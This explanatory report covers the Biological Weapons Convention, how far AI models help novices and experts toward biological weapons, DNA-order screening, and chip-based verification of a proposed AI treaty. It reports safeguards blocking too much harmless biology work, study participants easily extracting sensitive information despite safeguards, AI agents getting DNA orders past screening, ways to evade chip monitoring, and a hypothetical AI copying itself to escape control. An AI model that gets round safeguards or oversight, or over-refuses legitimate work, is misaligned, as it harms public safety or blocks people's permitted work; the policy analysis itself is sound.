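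Russia has blocked work under the Biological Weapons Convention more than once. In December 2024, many delegations wanted a special conference to set up two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to support cooperation on peaceful biology. Russia objected that the working group's mandate did not allow this, and the plan stopped. A year later, Russia's procedural objections reduced the treaty's annual meeting to formalities, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events (2025).

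The support unit calculated that delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report by the end of the August 2026 session. That figure overstates their progress, because the agreement is provisional until the whole text passes, and the remaining passages include the hardest ones. Exporting countries want to keep their right to refuse sales of sensitive biological goods, while some importing countries want to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as still deeply contested. On verification, CBW Events reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", although a year earlier President Trump had proposed an AI system to verify the treaty. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that China has called for a binding protocol with verification.

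Even if the group succeeds, the BWC will not get inspectors soon. The draft would create another working group, open to all parties, to discuss which compliance and verification measures might suit biology. VEREX had a similar task in 1991, but the new group would also consider legal, political and financial questions. The scientific review body would help sooner, because the parties now review new biology only briefly, every five years.

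The working group opened its final session in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and has five days to finish. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). If the delegates agree on a package, the 2027 review conference can adopt it. The chair wants parts of it to take effect at once, because the next review conference after that is not due until 2032.

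Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about a deal in August, but warned that without one the process could collapse and leave the parties where they were in 2021. A few delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie of CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. It bans only the use of biological weapons, so an investigation under it would begin after an attack.

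## What AI changes for the ban on biological weapons

The BWC has probably succeeded partly because few people know how to make a biological weapon. AI could help people with little training do what experts already can, which would increase the number of possible attackers. It could also help experts design agents that nobody could have designed before, which would make the worst possible attack more harmful.

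Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate threshold for each danger. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic effects. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026 the company was not certain that its Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold, but treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one.

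### Beginners at a computer and in a laboratory

AI clearly helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on hard problems. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models of 2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI beat experts without it, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards.

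Laboratory work also takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a real laboratory without being taught how to do the work. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use AI models with the safety filters turned off. The tasks, which used a harmless virus, together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

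The AI group did better at some tasks. About 69 per cent of them kept a batch of cells growing, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

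The trial had nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Given the success rate they actually found without AI, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They would have needed roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

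Some of the failures were also due to the models. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and join them. The trial counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used pieces and a technique that could have worked. Twelve finished, so the success rate for the manual work may have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the trial's count. The models had often given bad advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

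The trial therefore probably understates how much current models would help. It also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience changed how much AI helped, but nearly all their participants had little experience.

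Manual skill will also matter less if machines do the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested AI agents on three biology tasks that also required programming, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. A real robot following instructions from an OpenAI model assembled the intended DNA.

### Experts and new viruses

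In September 2025, the preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* reported the first working viruses with genomes written entirely by AI. The viruses infect only bacteria. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute took a small natural virus as a template and generated the genomes with two models called Evo, which learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. According to CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, the researchers built nearly 300 of the designs and 16 worked. A mixture of these viruses killed *E. coli* that had become resistant to the template virus, but a comparable mixture of natural viruses could not.

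James Lewis, a threat expert at the Washington think tank CEPA, wrote in August 2026 that American researchers had that month designed new viruses with AI for the first time. The preprint describing the work dates from September 2025.

A virus that infects people would be harder to design. The template has a genome of about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the virus that causes Covid-19. According to CAS, as genomes get longer, the number of designs that researchers have to build and test rises much faster than the cost of computing. The developers of Evo also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, though others can put them back. And researchers can test in a dish whether a virus kills bacteria, but not whether a new virus spreads from person to person. A government could run large animal experiments to find out more, but a small group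 could not.

General-purpose models help experts by saving time and filling gaps in their knowledge. Anthropic asked specialists in biological defence to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, and none of the experts the company has worked with has yet rated any model equal to a world-leading specialist. The model made errors of scale of a factor of ten or more, presented guesses as if they were established figures, and kept returning to the same design. People who already knew the subject were more likely to notice these problems.

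In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had biologists from other fields. Every team worked with Mythos 5.1 and somebody skilled in using AI. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the judges could not reliably identify their plans. Five teams are too few to prove much, but seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. AI may therefore already let a biologist work in a neighbouring field.

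When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November it decided that a newer version, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Judges estimated that teams using the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without it, up from 8.4 days for teams using the company's Opus 5.5, but no plan so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but wants the company to say what result would have changed it.

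MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, calls for independent risk assessments. That is a reasonable demand, because Anthropic sets the threshold, runs the tests and makes the decision. It revised the threshold for new weapons in August 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

### Safeguards that companies choose

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and hacking, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore applies its own version of the BWC's test of purpose, judging customers partly by who they are and what work they do.

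For everybody else, software has to assess the risk from the conversation, and a question about how a virus enters a cell may come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the two are often hard to tell apart. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut blocked conversations by about 85 per cent in August 2026 because it had been stopping too much harmless work. Anthropic still blocks dual-use work in fields such as virology.

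Safeguards differ between companies, and an attacker can choose the most permissive model. In 2025 OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* puts the later GPT-5.6 models in the same high-risk category. Yet SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that one of them refused only 66 per cent of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. The model answered 99 per cent of safe requests.

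### Why this strains a treaty between states

If an attacker spreads the work over several countries, as in the workflow Giordano describes, each government involved may believe it is complying with the BWC, and none may see enough of the plan to recognise it.

Governments can at least tell a company in their territory to block a customer, but they lack this control over published model weights because anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

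Publication also affects how companies judge the next release. When the AI company Reflection tested its model Beam, it measured whether Beam gave beginners more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, and the participants did no laboratory work. The comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is available. But if every company compares its model with the last one released, each release can add only a little risk while the total keeps growing. When one country allows a model to be released, the case for withholding similar models in other countries then becomes weaker.

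Security Council Resolution 1540 obliges states, including those outside the BWC, to keep biological weapons from private groups and to control related materials. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments but cannot inspect laboratories or punish states. Nearly every government has sent at least one report, but the reports list laws and give little information about whether officials enforce them.

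Because states carry out the resolution unevenly, Giordano proposes that the BWC's parties agree on specific standards for licensing laboratories, securing dangerous organisms and enforcing the rules, and that they help poorer states meet them. Governments could then report how far they meet those standards, rather than only that they have passed a law.

The resolution could also cover some AI models without amendment. Its definition of related materials includes technology that could help design a biological weapon, provided that a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. A government could therefore add certain biological AI models to its own list. But each government writes its own list, so a model that one country restricts might still be available to download from another.

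### The DNA order as a checkpoint

Someone who designs a virus on a computer still needs its DNA made, usually by a company that produces DNA to order. Companies that screen their orders compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening is the closest thing biology has to nuclear inspectors' control over plutonium, but it depends on companies noticing suspicious orders rather than on anyone tracking a stock of material.

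AI makes comparing sequences less reliable, because a newly designed virus may not closely resemble any on file. In tests by Liu and colleagues, AI agents beat the median expert at tasks that included getting DNA orders past screening. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria of a similar test for only one of ten dangerous organisms, and the company doubts that passing the test means the DNA would work. Checks on customers remain more reliable, because an unknown buyer without a laboratory is suspicious whatever sequence they order.

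Many leading companies in the United States already follow such standards (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2026). A bill from senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require all companies selling synthetic DNA to screen both orders and customers, according to a press release from Cotton's office, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026). The Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules. At the end of April 2026, AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action since its introduction in January.

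As long as screening DNA orders is voluntary, an attacker can look for a company that does not screen. Some laboratories also own desktop machines that make DNA, so a rule for companies that take orders would miss DNA made on these machines unless it also covered the machines' manufacturers.

### Amend the old treaty or write rules for AI?

Lewis thinks that calls for an international agreement on AI are premature. He would amend existing agreements instead, because AI can improve weapons but is not itself a weapon, and the BWC already bans biological weapons. His best argument is that nobody understands AI well enough yet to write a limit on it that would last. Governments that coordinate controls on missile exports, by contrast, can use range and payload, and they apply the strictest controls to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Lewis also sees little interest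 in serious talks among the leaders of China, Russia and the United States.

Lewis also argues that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He thinks AI changes neither problem. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1990s failed, which supports his point about difficulty. But Lewis is wrong that the only uses have been in a salad bar and a subway car. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk of infection also deters only attackers who want to survive. The experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it very strong at planning and logistics, so AI may help with some of the practical problems of using biological weapons.

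*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in November, has the opposite emphasis. Khotcholava argues that measures to strengthen the treaty must cover the full range of biological threats, including those that AI makes possible. This approach is compatible with amending the BWC, but it would not rely on the treaty's general wording to cover AI.

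INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts. Its supporters include Johns Hopkins, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and St Petersburg State University. Most of its 20 recommendations concern national policy. They call on governments to make safety tests of the riskiest models routine, consider limiting access to the weights of models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and require DNA suppliers and makers of desktop DNA synthesisers to screen for dangerous sequences. The experts also suggest a body to give BWC parties scientific advice on AI, but they ask governments only to explore new international agreements.

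The best reason for such measures is that the BWC bans biological weapons but gives governments almost no instructions about the AI models that might help to produce them. An amendment could add those instructions, so Lewis and the experts disagree more about whether anyone can yet write useful rules for AI than about the BWC. Bijl and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the treaty's definition and adding practical ways to apply it.

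The experts have the stronger case on timing, because governments can require customer checks and routine tests without agreeing on a permanent threshold for dangerous AI. Both measures would be worth having even if current models give beginners little help. Lewis is more convincing in opposing a separate treaty, because its drafters would have to define a dangerous model, which even Anthropic finds hard with full access to its own models.

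A larger version of Hong and colleagues' trial would help settle how much more is necessary. It would use current models and a harmless virus, and participants would have to obtain their own supplies and complete every step. If hardly anyone succeeded with AI, the physical work would still be the main barrier, and better enforcement of existing duties might be enough. Researchers could also send harmless test orders to DNA companies in many countries to see how many would supply a suspicious customer. If beginners often succeeded and suppliers often failed to stop them, governments would have good reason to restrict the models themselves, but they would need to agree on the restrictions before anyone published the weights.

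The most useful evidence on new viruses would be the share of AI designs that work as researchers move to longer genomes, still using viruses that infect only bacteria. A rising success rate would mean that experts needed fewer experiments, and therefore less of the equipment and staff that might reveal a secret programme. It is much harder to test safely whether AI can predict how a virus would spread among people, because a full test would require making the virus.

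## Carrying inspection over to chips and data centres

Companies train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks or months. A finished model is only a file, but the chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, power and cool. Many proposals for an AI treaty therefore focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, and give it the role that plutonium and enriched uranium have under the NPT.

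Few firms can make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. China has its own supply chain, but it is still developing. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, since a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city.

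### A draft agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text of the proposed agreement, with a commentary. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, condenses the agreement's fifteen articles.

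MIRI modelled Article I of its proposed agreement on Article I of the NPT but broadened the promise. Parties would not build superintelligence themselves, would prevent anyone in their territory from building it, and would assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop it elsewhere. This is closer to the BWC's universal ban than to the NPT. The United States and China would still have a special position, because they would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto.

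Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of training instead. It counts floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
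- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the proposed ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, many of which are public, but could not heavily retrain them.

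Under the hardware rules, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a group that stayed below the limit could break the ban only very slowly. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

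Scher and colleagues expect the search to get harder as clusters get smaller. In their timetable, governments are monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Getting the smallest clusters monitored takes two years, although Article V gives governments only 120 days for all clusters.

Limits on hardware would not be enough if researchers kept finding ways to train better models with less computing. Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient training, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A centre founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs is a precedent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of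 whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But tens of millions of people may have basic AI skills, and a small team working on a new approach might need only ordinary computers. AI systems also now write most of the code at the leading companies, so a secret project could need fewer people, leaving fewer who might reveal it.

Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they warn that "advancements in AI capabilities or development methods could hurt its efficacy". The proposal mainly controls training, which makes sense only if existing models cannot do much to create better ones. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously have this ability, but that judgement is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. Inspectors would now also need to check what models are doing when people run them, which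 Scher and colleagues expect to become more difficult, and perhaps impossible, as models improve.

### What inspectors could check

In Iraq, inspectors learnt that a state's declaration can be correct without being complete. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the same distinction to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of compute are real and permitted, and that nobody is using large amounts of compute without declaring it. A cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade, so the system is only about as good as the weaker check.

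Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, three technical and three that rely on people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also examines physical inspection of data centres. The table shows the state of each kind of evidence when these reports appeared.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and registers | Where owners say their chips are, and what they say the chips do | Possible now, but weak without other checks |
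| Site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Possible now, if governments allow access |
| Security features inside chips | Which programs a chip has run, and roughly where it is | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Needs research and new equipment |
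| Power meters and other sensors | Whether a site's total activity fits the declared work | Needs research and secure equipment |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false records and forbidden research | Possible now, but depends on people talking |
| National intelligence | Large hidden sites, smuggling and secret projects | In use now, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

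A chip could reveal its location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from that server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips that enforce the rules themselves, for example by stopping after a fixed amount of computing, but acknowledges that such hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that it would take two to five years to develop chips that inspectors could monitor securely from a distance. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

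Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for computing work much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. The owner keeps a log of every job. Inspectors pick some jobs and repeat parts of them on a small computer cluster that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. They then subtract the confirmed work from everything the chips could have done, and the remainder has to be too small for a forbidden training run.

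The share of chip-hours that inspectors cannot explain would have to be very small. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10^24 FLOP takes a single H100 chip about 281,000 hours. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could explain 99 per cent of them, the other 720,000 would be enough for two forbidden runs. Measurement error causes the same problem at large plutonium plants.

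Inspectors could get round this by requiring slower cables between groups of chips. With current methods, chips training a model together have to exchange far more data than chips running a finished one. A group of, say, 128 chips could be allowed to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. A group that size would need three months of uninterrupted work to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is much harder to hide than 1 per cent of every chip's time. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would stop working if researchers found ways to train with much less communication, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on training across many sites.

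Governments and companies will also worry that inspectors could steal their models. Some chips can already run a test that both sides have approved and release only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could hack current versions.

### Chips compared with plutonium

Like plutonium, chips are hard to make and can be in only one place at a time. But chips go out of date within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands, so a hidden stock of chips loses value unless somebody keeps replacing it. Most of the other differences between them make chips harder to control.

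Chips do not emit radiation that identifies them. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. Most data-centre electricity goes to non-AI work. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state could probably hide such a cluster if it had the chips, and that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Under the MIRI limits, a hidden cluster of this size would matter a great deal because it could reach 10^24 FLOP in 56 hours and, in a year, put about 150 times that much computing into a single model.

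Chips at different sites can train a model together over cables, whereas plutonium stolen from several stores has to be gathered in one place to make a bomb. Google has already trained a model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among twenty sites. Even if dividing them made training 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could afford it.

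Inspectors can count new chips as they leave the factory, but they cannot find older chips that companies sold before anyone planned to track them. People might also pool the graphics chips in gaming computers, as they have done to mine cryptocurrencies, though intelligence agencies or a whistleblower would probably notice a scheme large enough to matter.

AI chips have too much civilian value for governments to take the simplest option, which is to destroy them and close the factories. After that, a state that changed its mind might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips running existing models under supervision, much as the IAEA lets states operate reactors. That would make the breakout time very short. A government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the forbidden threshold in less than three hours, although one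 run of that size would not necessarily produce anything dangerous.

The most important difference from nuclear inspection arises after training. Diverting plutonium leaves a gap in the store, but someone can copy a model's weights without moving a chip or making the register wrong. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the proposed limit, but runs on a single H100. Chip controls can therefore delay the creation of a model much more effectively than they can limit its use.

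### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls partly test whether anyone can keep track of chips. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

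Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect shipments. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is also investigating.

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. At that year's prices, they would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion, and they would be enough for 20 to 200 hidden clusters of 5,000 chips. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, but nobody outside the smuggling networks seems to know the number of smuggled chips to within a factor of ten.

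The smuggling shows that a narrow supply chain does not by itself make chips traceable. It is weaker evidence that a treaty would fail, because export controls lack most of what makes nuclear accounting work. A seller has little power over a chip after the sale, and the government of the country where it ends up may welcome it. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each chip to a declared site, and a government that kept them out would be breaking the agreement. But a large stock of uncounted chips would already exist when the agreement began, and the Chinese government would have to help find them.

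Even a perfect register would not show who is using a chip. American lawmakers also worry that Chinese companies use the internet to access restricted chips abroad, which involves no smuggling. Data centres would have to check their customers, as DNA suppliers do.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy often object that a nuclear weapon has one purpose while AI has thousands. Supporters of compute controls can reply that they are comparing chips with uranium, which also has peaceful uses. That answers the objection for large training runs, but once a model exists, inspectors still have to tell its harmful uses from the harmless ones.

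Another common criticism is that software is invisible and changes too quickly for inspectors to follow. Mauricio Baker replies in a 2023 study, which Hatz discusses, that inspectors can concentrate on hardware, and that the remaining difficulties could become no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. But this depends on governments developing inspection methods in advance, and most of the technical methods are unfinished.

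Critics also point out that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. This seems a smaller obstacle, because chemical weapons inspectors already visit private factories and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

Hatz argues more generally that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to trust chip inspections.

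The case studies by Wasil and colleagues suggest that political disputes can stop inspections even when the technology works. Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later because of Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could check the other's compliance as well as before. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, makes every decision unanimously. Russia has blocked updates to the control lists, and the group has no procedure for expelling a member.

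Wasil and colleagues see a two-country agreement as one way to avoid such deadlock, though the Russian case shows that such an agreement may collapse when relations worsen. The MIRI draft could also deadlock, because its challenge inspections need the approval of every council member, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the CWC, the accused government has no veto. The MIRI draft would partly make up for the veto by having each country run its own intelligence effort and by keeping inspectors permanently at declared sites. Permanent inspection has a precedent in the first START treaty, which let inspectors stay at certain missile plants around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item.

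### Where counting is enough

Chip inspections would help most with racing. If the United States and China both granted access, each could see whether the other was building a very large data centre, whether chips had left a declared site, and whether the cables there were fast enough for large-scale training. Inspectors could do all this without understanding how any model works, so the argument from human limits has little force here. They would be much less likely to find a few thousand chips that had never been registered, and counting chips would not reveal a better training method.

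Someone also has to decide how much computing is too much. Baker and colleagues point out that even solid proof that a model took fewer than a set number of operations would not show that the model was safe. The IAEA's figure of 8 kg is also a judgement, but it rests on well-understood physics and tested bombs. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues call their own thresholds guesses. The danger point could be a hundred times higher than 10^24 FLOP, or a new technique could put it lower. Approving training techniques and judging what a running model is doing also require an understanding of AI that inspectors cannot get by counting chips.

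This matters most for loss of control. A low enough limit on training could prevent a dangerous system from being built. But if the system already existed and had copied itself to many small computers, a register of large clusters would be of little help in finding it. Chip controls would also do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can already download. If an attacker used one of these models to plan a biological weapon, customer checks by DNA suppliers would be more useful than data-centre inspections.

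## Why states join, comply, cheat and leave

Inspectors can count plutonium or chips only where a government lets them in, and their findings matter only if other governments act on them. If the argument from human limits is right about motivation, states would be expected to refuse burdensome treaties, or to sign them and cheat. Most states have joined the NPT and complied with it, but the few that cheated often faced a slow or weak response.

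### The NPT bargain

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT renounce the bomb and admit inspectors in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. Many of the more than 180 governments that accepted these terms have never built a reactor. For a lot of them, the bigger benefit is that their neighbours make the same promise and have to let inspectors check it. Argentina and Brazil both enriched uranium outside international inspection in the 1980s. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other, and by 1998 both had joined the NPT. Each had much less to gain from a bomb once the other had given up the option.

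Both formal rewards, civilian nuclear help and disarmament, have caused trouble. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann later found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Disarmament has stopped well short of zero, with about 12,000 warheads remaining, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its arsenal. In 2017, impatient governments wrote a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. Finke notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that none of the treaty's 95 signatories has nuclear weapons.

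Alliances and threats probably did more than either reward. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that the NPT worked because the major powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. South Korea was both protected and threatened. In the early 1970s its government feared that American troops would leave, began secret work towards a bomb and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium. The United States called the alliance into question. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the purchase in 1976.

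All of this required little concern for strangers or future generations, but the protection had to last. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its soil in the 1990s after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states like Ukraine may press for nuclear technology of their own as the old guarantees weaken.

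### Whether treaties change what states do

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that by the 1970s there might be 15 to 25 states with nuclear weapons. There were four at the time and there are nine now. Supporters of the NPT often credit the treaty with the difference, but Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had good reason to choose an alarming figure. The comparison also can't separate the treaty's effect from the effects of alliances and of the cost and difficulty of making a bomb.

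Of the five states that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1963, only North Korea had ever been a party to the NPT before building one. This might only mean that states that wanted the bomb stayed out of the treaty, not that the treaty restrained its members. Suppose 90 of 100 states have no interest in nuclear weapons and join a treaty against them, while the other ten refuse and build bombs. No member builds a bomb, but the treaty hasn't changed what any state does.

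Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared states inside and outside the NPT, adjusting for their estimate of how inclined each state already was to accept such commitments. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself matters. It is not conclusive, because few states have ever tried to build a bomb, and because American pressure could push a government both to join and to stop its weapons work, as it did in South Korea.

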